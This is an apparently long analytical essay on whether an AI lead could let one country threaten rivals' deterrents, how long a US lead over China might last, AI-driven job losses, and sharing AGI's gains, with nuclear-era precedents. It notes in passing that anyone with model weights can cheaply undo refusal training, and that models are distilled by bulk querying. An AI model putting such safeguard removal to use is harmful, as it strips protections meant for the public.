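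Most countermeasures to a disarming strike take time to put in place. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than a threatened country can adapt, and they see a fast intelligence explosion as the most dangerous case. Something similar happened on a small scale during parts of the 1960s to 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy its whole arsenal.

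AI could give the United States an advantage that rivals would find harder to detect. A rival would notice millions of new sensors in the sea, but it might not notice a sudden improvement in how well the United States analyses the data it already collects. The American government would still have to trust the analysis enough to act on it. Lalwani asks whether a president would launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because an AI system rated it certain that all of China's had been found.

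### How long would a lead last?

Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from two to nine months. In April an opinion article in The Cipher Brief put it at two or three months. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that China's best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind and the gap was growing. An independent index showed a steady gap instead, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading downloadable Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports.

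A model's ranking can change within weeks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September, The Korea Times reported. In late November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Ahmed notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese models' scores.

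The estimates also differ because models are stronger in some areas than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was further behind in cybersecurity, software and abstract reasoning. More importantly, most of these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The American lead in the abilities that matter most in a conflict could therefore be longer than the published estimates.

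Copying shortens the lead. In September, American security agencies said that Chinese developers had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, partly through premium subscriptions that they buy in bulk and share between teams. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and said that distillation is a normal technique that American developers use on Chinese models, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

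Distillation requires querying a model, so it doesn't help much with one that its developer keeps secret. Stealing the model's weights could close most of a gap overnight, and Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But copying can also become harder. Ahmed attributes the recent estimate of nine months partly to better defences against distillation and partly to new American rules that stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other Asian countries.

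An intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a large one. The Decoder reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all said in 2026 that their models were already accelerating their research. If a century of technological progress happened in a decade, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. The rival would still be only six months from having the same technology, but that period could be very dangerous.

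So far, the evidence does not show the leader getting steadily further ahead. If AI-assisted research strongly favoured whoever was ahead, the gap should have grown steadily since 2025. On the British measure, it shrank until the summer. Ahmed describes growth since then, but that growth has other plausible causes, such as the chip rules. The lead could still grow rapidly later, when AI can do much more of the research.

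A lead also has to last long enough for the leader to turn better AI into military power. The Cipher Brief points out that the American military can take more than a year to certify a new model, which is longer than any of the estimates of the lead. The United States plans to launch the first of its new radar satellites in 2028, and Pimpale's forecast is for the mid-2030s. Unless the lead grows, China would have equally good AI long before the United States had built enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors to threaten China's deterrent, leaving the United States with only a head start in construction. A lead of a few months could matter most in cyberattacks and codebreaking, which need no new factories.

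### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The National Security Agency called the findings, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use, CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports.

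In this case, a lead in AI produced something an intelligence service would badly want, and one government learned about it early. Because the companies are withholding the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the US government knew before it warned anyone. Intelligence agencies already store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so even a brief advantage could expose years of a rival's secrets.

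The case is weaker evidence of a lasting advantage. Two companies made the discovery independently, so a third with similar models could probably make it too, and OpenAI and Anthropic warn that American labs are not the only ones. A Chinese developer six to nine months behind might make the same discovery in 2027, or sooner if someone stole the findings, a risk that CBS News raises.

A defence was also available before the attack. The weaknesses don't affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. Post-quantum protection already covers 70 percent of British internet traffic. A country that is behind in AI can adopt the same standards, which fits Fearon's view that defenders have good options without AGI. The rest of the switch will be slow, however. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but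 Britain's target for its most important services is 2031. A new standard also can't protect messages that a rival has already intercepted.

The findings also don't show that AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent. American and British officials see no immediate and widespread threat, and nobody has said publicly which algorithms are weak or how practical an attack would be. The printed random codes that Fearon recommends for nuclear orders don't depend on this kind of mathematics.

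The effect on trust may last longer than the advantage. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described attacks that its Claude model helped find on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. In December, both companies withheld the details from the public and shared them with one government. The announcement that the weaknesses existed warned everyone, including China, but a government that wanted to exploit them could have said nothing. China's government now has to wonder what else American companies have found. In September, its minister of state security had already named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of new cybersecurity threats, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026).

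## Could job losses caused by another country's AI lead to conflict?

Another country's AI could seriously harm a state without threatening its nuclear weapons. If American AI systems did much of the world's office work, people elsewhere would lose jobs and American companies would take a large share of the money. Other governments would have less tax revenue just as more of their citizens needed help, and they might blame the United States.

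Early evidence supports parts of this scenario, but the claim that hardship would lead to armed conflict is conjecture. Nobody can test it yet, because AI has not caused mass unemployment in any country. The nearest precedents, such as competition from Chinese factories, led mostly to voter anger and tariffs.

### A worked example

A hypothetical country exports office services. The numbers are invented, but the industry is about the size of the Philippine one. Two million people answer calls, process claims and keep accounts for foreign clients, and each earns $10,000 a year. The industry brings in $40 billion a year. Half goes to wages and half to rent, equipment and profits. The government taxes the wages at 20 percent and the rest at 10 percent.

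A company in the leading country then offers AI that can do half this work for a quarter of the price. The clients cancel half their contracts, a million people lose their jobs, and the government pays each of them $3,000 a year.

| Each year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| Jobs in the industry | 2 million | 1 million |
| Tax from the industry | $6 billion | $3 billion |
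| Support for displaced workers | none | $3 billion |

The government is $6 billion a year worse off. If half of the displaced workers find new jobs at half their old pay, the loss is still $4 billion a year.

The AI company earns $5 billion for work that used to cost $20 billion, and the clients save the other $15 billion. If 70 percent of the clients are in the leading country, that country as a whole gains $15.5 billion.

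The government could block foreign AI, but that would not bring the jobs back, because the clients are abroad and use the AI there. A tax would also miss the AI used abroad. If local companies buy $2 billion of foreign AI, a 10 percent tax raises $200 million. Copying the technology would help more, since a local AI company might win some of the $5 billion and pay tax on it, but its product would replace the same workers. Confronting the leading country could add to the losses. If 70 percent of the remaining exports also go there, a complete break in trade would cost another $14 billion a year.

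*The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamas, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about bans. In its model, an advanced economy owns all the computing power and an emerging economy does routine office work. A ban on autonomous AI in the emerging economy does little to help its less skilled workers and harms its most knowledgeable ones. A worldwide restriction helps less skilled workers, but the emerging economy can't impose one alone.

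### Is AI already taking outsourced jobs?

Korinek and Stiglitz warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could reverse the gains developing countries had made from half a century of joining the world economy. AI tends to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which many of these countries sell, and to create markets in which a few winners take most of the profit.

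AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) describes a path to growth that developing countries might lose. South Korea's income per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020. The country began with simple goods that low wages made competitive, and its workers learned skills that later industries could use. Kenya hopes to start with services instead and wants a million outsourcing jobs within five years. If AI costs less than a Kenyan worker, low wages no longer attract foreign clients.

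India and the Philippines have the most to lose soon if AI replaces outsourced work. Outsourcing employs nearly 6 million Indians and produces about 7 percent of India's GDP, according to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat*. The Philippine industry employs nearly 2 million people and gets about 70 percent of its work from North America.

Neither India's IT industry nor the Philippines' call-centre industry has collapsed so far. India's five largest IT companies lost 6,981 employees in the year to March 2026, after adding 12,798 the year before, according to Business Standard's *How to embrace AI*. They added 16,055 in the next six months, although Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) describes hiring as subdued. Some of the pressure is on prices instead of jobs. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services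 Sector Contracts as Clients Demand More* (2026) reports that clients are demanding steep price cuts from Indian companies. In the Philippines, call centres and similar businesses recently added about 60,000 workers, but Punongbayan's *AI was supposed to kill this industry* cautions that they might have hired more without AI.

Job advertisements show a clearer effect. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI has cut monthly listings in South Asia by about 20 percent for the white-collar jobs it can most easily replace. Listings fell by only 1.6 percent across all the South Asian firms studied, but they fell more at the local branches of multinationals, which can move work between countries more easily. Some studies find that AI increases the offshoring of services in general, while others find a decrease or no effect.

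Forecasts are much gloomier than the data. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University estimates that India will lose nearly 2 million jobs over five years, even after counting new ones. In Ide and Talamas's model, the effect depends on how good AI becomes. Basic AI competes with routine workers in poorer countries. More sophisticated AI adds to the problem-solving capacity of rich countries, which then need more people to do routine work, so outsourcing could grow. But AGI could do both kinds of work, and if the computing power to run it became cheap enough, routine workers would no longer be shielded from competition with AI.

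### Which countries are most exposed?

According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), 14.2 percent of jobs in high-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income ones. Other estimates are much higher because they count every job that AI might change. The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates that more than one in four workers in the Philippines is in an occupation exposed to generative AI, the highest share in South East Asia, according to BBC's *'I feel like I dug my own grave'*. The ILO expects many of these jobs to change rather than disappear.

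A country with low average exposure to AI can still have a serious problem. In Kenya, finance, IT and professional services provided only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have tried to build up service exports, in a region where youth unemployment in some countries exceeds 25 to 30 percent and the unemployed are often educated. Developing economies may suffer disruption from AI before they see its benefits, according to a joint ILO and World Bank study of 135 countries.

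### Who gets the profits and the tax revenue?

Even if AI makes a country richer, its government may not collect much more tax. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, points out that most rich countries tax income from work far more heavily than income from capital. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that no one pays payroll tax on an AI system that replaces an employee. Poorer countries usually depend less on taxing wages, which gives them some protection, but many also have weaker safety nets.

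Workers' share of American income has declined in recent decades, and many economists expect AI to speed this up, according to Brookings' *Future tax policy*. The World Bank cites early European evidence that each doubling of a region's AI innovation lowers workers' share by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 52 percent. The change is small so far, and it moves money from workers to owners without moving it abroad.

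*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI belongs to foreign companies, which send about 13 percent of the country's output abroad every period. Ordinary corporate tax captures little of this money in the long run because the money leaves as licence fees. A levy on AI revenue or a tax on the fees captures more. The 13 percent figure comes from the model's assumptions, and no real country pays anything close to it today.

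Chips and AI developers are concentrated in a few rich countries, which can decide how to tax them. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI models, argues that other countries will be left behind. Several of these are trying to build their own AI. AI Frontiers reports that an alliance of African countries has set up a $60 billion fund for this.

### Do lost jobs make countries more nationalist?

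The best evidence on how foreign competition changes politics comes from the rapid growth of Chinese exports. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the United States and attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports.

In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), Colantone and Stanig studied how competition from Chinese imports affected elections in 15 Western European countries from 1988 to 2007. Chinese goods competed directly with industries in some regions but not others. To avoid confusing China's growth with problems inside Europe, they used Chinese exports to the United States to predict how hard each region would be hit. When the shock to a region was one standard deviation larger (a typical difference between regions), radical-right parties gained about 1.7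 percentage points. This is a noticeable gain for parties that averaged roughly 5 percent of the vote.

Voters don't all react the same way, though. Autor, Dorn and colleagues found in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020) that American areas exposed to Chinese competition moved towards conservative Republicans if they had white majorities and towards liberal Democrats if they didn't. Nationalist voters also may not want a war. Many of the parties that gained in Europe were isolationist, and the United States responded to Chinese competition with tariffs, starting in 2018.

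AI could cause a larger and faster shock than Chinese imports did, so these results may understate its effects. But workers may find it harder to blame a foreign country for software than for a factory that moved abroad. In November 2026 a group of Philippine outsourcing workers threatened a national work stoppage over AI. They demanded retraining, income protection and safeguards against layoffs from their own government, their employers and the regional bloc ASEAN, according to the Daily Tribune's *BPO employees to halt work if AI threats not resolved* (2026). Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise worries that displacement could cause a violent backlash within societies.

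### Do leaders start wars to distract from trouble at home?

A government that can't fix unemployment might pick a fight abroad to rally citizens behind it. Political scientists call this diversionary conflict. The usual example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982, when the ruling generals faced a deep economic crisis and large protests. But M. Taylor Fravel's *The Limits of Diversion* (2010) found little evidence that domestic unrest was the main reason for the invasion.

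Statistical studies also disagree. Oneal and Tir (2006), in *Does the Diversionary Use of Force Threaten the Democratic Peace?*, examined disputes between 1921 and 2001. They found that slow economic growth made democracies more likely to start a dispute in which people died, but had no such effect on autocracies. Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, studied leaders between 1919 and 1992 and found that those in greater danger of losing office were less likely to start a crisis. Both could be right, since one study measures economic growth and the other measures leaders' risk of losing office, but neither supports a general rule that hardship leads to war.

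China's record also suggests that its government does not usually start conflicts abroad to distract from unrest at home. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949 and found that its government had offered compromises in 17. It was often most willing to compromise when it faced unrest at home, because it wanted its neighbours' help or at least peaceful borders.

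Germany in the 1930s is the most worrying case. Unemployment reached about six million in early 1932, and the Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932. Mass unemployment can therefore help bring to power a government that wants war, though it usually doesn't. The United States, where the Depression was about as deep, became more isolationist.

### Why a war over jobs is unlikely

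AI may also be hurting workers in the leading country. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used American payroll records and found no economy-wide job losses from AI. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't say how much of the gap AI caused, and it shrinks when they account for education. Liu (2025), in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, used American job advertisements and found that demand for the jobs AI could most easily replace had fallen by 18 percent relative to others by the third year after ChatGPT's launch.

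The World Bank compared 84 economies and found that ChatGPT had reduced advertisements for jobs it could replace mainly in high-income countries, with no statistically significant effect elsewhere. If this continues, American workers may demand limits on AI before foreign governments do.

Countries that import AI also gain from it. The World Bank estimates that AI could make 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries meaningfully more productive, almost four times the share at risk of automation. A clinic with too few doctors may benefit from cheap foreign AI even as a call centre in the same city closes. Low- and middle-income countries also supply about a third of the world's exports of AI-related goods, such as chips and electronics. A government that cut itself off from the leading country would lose some of these benefits, and the people who enjoyed them would object.

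A government that still wants to act has much less drastic options than war. It can tax foreign AI, require companies to keep some human staff, or subsidise its own developers. It might also accept compensation from the leading country, if it believed the offer. None would fully solve the problem in the worked example, but neither would war. Bombing a data centre would not make foreign clients rehire a million workers, and other companies would probably still sell the same AI.

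The countries most exposed through outsourcing are also unlikely attackers. The Philippines is a treaty ally of the United States and depends on it for defence, and India has no rivalry with it comparable to China's. China has strong AI of its own and few people there use ChatGPT, so the AI that displaces Chinese office workers will usually be Chinese. A study cited by the WorldBank, based on job advertisements from 2018 to 2024, already found losses in China, especially in entry-level and highly paid work.

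American AI could hurt China more by making American factories so productive that they undersold Chinese exports. China's leaders might then expect the deep and lasting economic decline that Copeland considers dangerous. Unemployment might also make them less willing to back down in a crisis over Taiwan, although Fravel's evidence suggests that it could make them more willing. Both possibilities are speculative, and in either case the job losses would only add to a rivalry that already had other causes.

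## Would rivals accept a share of the gains from the country in the lead?

A leading country that wanted to avoid war could offer its rivals part of its income from AGI. If AGI makes the leader rich enough, even a small fraction of that income could be worth more to a rival than anything the rival could win by fighting.

Suppose two rival countries each produce 50 units a year, and AGI then raises the leader's output to 500. If the leader gives the other country a tenth of this every year, the other country's income doubles to 100. Conquering the leader before AGI arrived would have given it at most the same 100, and only if it captured the leader's whole economy undamaged. The leader keeps 450, nine times what it started with. Rendall and colleagues mention that growth on this scale might largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict.

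A rival is less likely to accept an offer if an attack could change who gets AGI first, as it might in a close race, than if it could only delay the leader. Suppose the country that is behind could sabotage the leader's programme and then have an even chance of getting AGI first. It would expect 275 a year (halfway between 500 and 50), minus the costs of the attack, so it would probably reject an offer of 100. AGI increases both what the leader can pay and what a rival could gain by taking the lead.

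### What could the leader share?

The simplest thing to share is money. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits, and that they do so before they have a serious chance of earning them. What a company owes depends on its profits as a share of the world's total output, with brackets like those of an income tax:

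| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company that has promised to share its gains makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.4 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under 10 percent of its profits, or about $49 per person if the world has 10 billion people. The promise costs little to make because few companies will ever earn so much. For a company with a 1 percent chance of earning that much, they put the expected cost at about $650 million in today's terms, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

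O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause could reduce hostile competition between countries because, unlike most taxes, it could pay people abroad. But it would bind companies, not governments, and companies might find loopholes. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI started with a similar rule, which capped investors' returns and promised everything above the cap to its non-profit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025, when it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and the promise had started to look expensive.

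A country could also share access to its AI systems or the resources for building them, such as chips, data and training for engineers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests offering access to safe AI as a reward for joining an agreement that might restrict military AI. Most work on benefit sharing, however, is about poorer countries. For example, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) worry in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that billions of people will miss out. Dennis and colleagues do consider whether a dominant United States might share benefits with its competitors to reassure them, but they expect this to be harder politically and riskier for security. The United States already shares some security information with China, including data that helps prevent satellite collisions, but gives up very little by doing so.

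Ownership would give rivals a more permanent stake. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, buy shares in the company that develops AGI, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. A rival's leaders and wealthy citizens would then profit from the company's success. But a share of the profits need not bring much control. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If the founders held 1 percent of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes, and a country with 20 percent of the shares would have less than 2 percent.

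The most ambitious proposals would have countries build AGI together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI" (named after the European physics laboratory), whose members would share the cost of a large computing cluster. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a detailed plan in which the United States and eight other democracies would found the project. The United States would own 52 percent and the other founders a combined 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go free to countries that stop training frontier models, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale.

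China could join but would not be a founder. Its free stake would be about 1 percent, since half the free shares are split equally among countries and half according to population. If it bought every share on sale, it would have about 24 percent. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, which the United States could block but China could not block on its own.

### Would the leader keep paying?

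A promise to share money also faces the commitment problem, because a dominant leader could stop paying. Governments already break much smaller promises. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of their national income on foreign aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded this in 2023. The leader in the example gives away 10 percent, and gives it to a rival rather than to the world's poorest people.

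The leading country could put up collateral. Patell and Guest discuss an escrow in which a third party would hold assets that the United States would lose if it broke a promise not to threaten other countries' survival. A similar arrangement could secure payments to rivals. One problem is when to return the assets, since the United States could wait until it had them back and then break its promise. Patell and Guest propose keeping a large number of American AI chips permanently in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them.

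Another problem is how much collateral to demand. The leader in the example would save 50 a year by defaulting. With a discount factor of 0.9, that saving is worth 500 today, so the leader would have to put up collateral worth a full year of its output. If its economy kept growing, even collateral that large might become trivial. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the escrow over time, or including things that AGI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A country strong enough to ignore its promises might also be strong enough to take the collateral back by force, unless the host destroyed it first.

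A rival that receives payments may come to depend on them. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which has planned around shared benefits could be more vulnerable after losing them than if it had never received any. The payer can then ask for favours in return for continuing to pay. It could also attach conditions from the start, such as requiring the recipient to use only the payer's cloud services or not to develop competing models. These would leave the recipient even less able to manage alone.

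### Would a rival rather be richer or closer to the leader?

In the example, the payment doubles the other country's income, but the two countries started as equals and the leader now has four and a half times as much. To restore equality, the leader would have to give away 225, or 45 percent of its output.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that liberal theories misunderstand why states hesitate to cooperate. In his view, states worry that a partner who gains more today will be a stronger enemy tomorrow. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco says that a state will refuse a deal that favours its partner even if the state itself would make "large absolute gains". Suppose a deal brings 50 to the country that is behind and 400 to the leader, and the country that is behind subtracts some fraction of the leader's gain from its own.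 If that fraction is more than one-eighth, it considers itself worse off than with no deal.

But refusing the money would not undo the leader's gain. Without the payment, the two countries would have 500 and 50, which is worse for the second country in both absolute and relative terms. A government that cares only about its relative position should therefore take a gift with no conditions. It has a reason to refuse if the leader wants something in return. If it had to end its own AGI programme, for example, it would lose its chance of catching up.

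Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains can obstruct cooperation between two states but argues that they matter much less when more states are involved. If many countries accept a deal, a country that refuses falls behind all of them. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect of having more states does not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

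The disagreement matters more for countries such as India, Brazil or France than for the United States and China, since even Snidal expects trouble when there are two main rivals. Such countries already live with stronger powers and would mostly compare themselves with one another, so they are probably more likely than China to accept a share. China's answer would also depend on whether its leaders expected their nuclear deterrent to survive. If they did, as Fearon thinks they should, falling behind economically would be unpleasant but would not threaten China's survival.

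### Who writes the terms?

A government may refuse a deal that would benefit its people if the deal threatens its own power. In 1947 the United States invited the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to take part in the Marshall Plan, its programme to rebuild Europe's economies. Stalin refused, partly because he feared American influence in Eastern Europe. He also forced Czechoslovakia to withdraw after it had agreed to attend the first conference, which preserved his control but deprived its people of the aid.

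Sharing the gains from AGI could raise the same fear. Dennis and colleagues discuss whether to pay individuals directly or pay their governments, and note that direct payments would let outsiders decide how to distribute resources inside another country. If the United States sent every Chinese citizen a monthly cheque, the Chinese government might feel more threatened than if the United States sent nothing. But if the money went to the Chinese government, American voters might object to funding a rival's army.

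Voters in the leading country may oppose sharing the gains even if none of the money reaches the rival's army, because job losses at home would create competing demands for it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, also emphasise how strongly the rivalry between the United States and China affects where AI's benefits go. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important, which is also when a worried rival would most need the reassurance.

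### Which kinds of sharing are hardest to reverse?

A rival that doubts the leading country's promises should prefer benefits that the country can't take back, but those are also the benefits the rival could best use against it.

| What the leader shares | How the leader could reverse it | What the rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payments | Stop paying | Income, which it could spend on anything |
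| Remote access to AI | Switch it off | Useful services that the leader can monitor and limit |
| Shares in AI companies | Freeze, tax or confiscate them | Profits and perhaps some votes |
| Exported chips | Refuse to sell replacements | Computing power for its own AI, including military AI |
| Model weights | Impossible once the rival has a copy | A powerful system that it can modify |
| Joint control | Seize the project by force | A say in what gets built, and perhaps a veto |

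The leading country could take back a rival's shares more easily than it might seem. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and China's government could expect the same treatment in a war over Taiwan. Bostrom would protect foreign shareholders with laws and treaties, and by placing data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. He also hopes that investors in the leading country would defend everyone's property rights to protect their own. Pressure from investors might restrain a government in normal times, but governments at war often confiscate enemy property.

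Sharing model weights shows the trade-off most clearly. The leader could never take them back, but it also couldn't limit the rival to peaceful uses, since Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Weights also lose value as newer models appear, so if AI were improving fast, a rival with last year's model and no right to the next one might soon be nearly as far behind as before.

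Sharing technology could also intensify the race. Dennis and colleagues cite a model in which sharing narrows the gap, so a country that would have given up decides it has a chance of winning. Sharing money is less likely to have this effect, unless the recipient spends it on chips.

Joint control could avoid some of these problems, because no member would have the whole system. Forethought's plan would split the encrypted weights among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. It would also give every founder's leaders a switch that could shut down the data centres. These measures would protect America's partners from the United States but would leave China unprotected, because it would have neither a switch nor a piece of the weights. Giving China both would make the offer far more convincing, but would also let it halt the project at any time.

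### The Baruch Plan and Atoms for Peace

The United States has twice offered to share a technology it led in. In June 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would help countries use nuclear energy peacefully. No country could veto the punishment of violators. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

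The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with bombs banned and destroyed first and controls afterwards. Under Baruch's version, it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs and could change its mind. It also expected America's friends to outvote it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

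Better terms might not have worked. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he might have rejected any deal that left him without one. China's leaders could likewise want their own AGI, however generous the American offer. Bostrom concedes that rivals might continue their own projects even if they owned shares in an American one and trusted the United States to respect their property.

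In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a much less demanding plan, Atoms for Peace. Countries with nuclear material would contribute some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. Neither superpower had to give up its weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 with both superpowers as members. It never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower had described, but its inspections later helped make possible the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology.

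Atoms for Peace attracted countries that wanted reactors. It did not stop the arms race, and the American stockpile grew from about 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The program also spread knowledge and equipment that countries could use for weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

India learned the risk of depending on a supplier when it lost American fuel for its Tarapur power station. The United States had agreed in 1963 to provide the fuel for 30 years. After India's nuclear test, Congress passed a law that required stricter inspections, India refused them, and the United States stopped supplying the fuel. Each government thought the other had broken the spirit of the deal. India was able to replace the United States with France in 1982, but if only one country had AGI, its rivals might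 have no other supplier.

Dennis and colleagues mention a proposal, modeled on Atoms for Peace, for a group of countries to share the benefits of AI and agree not to spread high-risk models to outsiders. The nuclear record suggests that such a group could attract countries that are unlikely to build AGI themselves. An offer to China would have to overcome the problems that Baruch faced.

### When would a rival believe the offer?

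If the leader starts sharing its gains while its rival can still hurt it, the rival can see whether the payments arrive. But even several years of reliable payments would reveal little about what the leader would do once it no longer had to pay. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive country has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a war before it is dominant, so it would pay too.

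A promise to share the gains is more believable if the rival can punish the leader for breaking it. The rival might hold chips on its own territory, control something the leader needs to make more of them, or have nuclear weapons that the leader can't destroy. The rival also doesn't need to trust the leader as much if it can keep its own AI programme. China would find it easier to accept a deal that required it to slow down or limit dangerous military systems than one that required it to stop, since it could return to full development if the payments ended.

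The two sides could also exchange concessions in small steps, so that neither had to give up much before the other did. Under Baruch's plan, by contrast, the Soviet Union would have had to wait until the end for the most important American concession. But a gradual exchange takes time, and a fast intelligence explosion might make the leader dominant before it was complete.

AGI might eventually solve part of this problem. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that it could monitor agreements and help countries make binding commitments. A government might, for example, put an AI system in charge of payments and make it unable to obey an order to stop them. But the rival would need proof, before the leader became dominant, that the system worked as described and that the leader had no secret way to override it. Nobody can yet provide such proof for advanced AI.

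## How often have states attacked to stop a rival from gaining power?

A government that doesn't trust its rival's promises can attack before the rival becomes too strong. The closest precedent for attacking an AI programme is attacking a nuclear programme, since a rival's first bomb also threatens a sudden and lasting loss of power. Governments have often considered such attacks but seldom carried them out, and none has carried one out in peacetime against a country that already had nuclear weapons.

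### Attacks that governments considered but rejected

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some Americans wanted to use them before the Soviet Union could build its own. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic bombs. President Truman never came close to ordering such an attack. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946. Even in 1949, an American military study found that dropping the 133 bombs in the war plan at the time would cut Soviet industry by 30 to 40 percent, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

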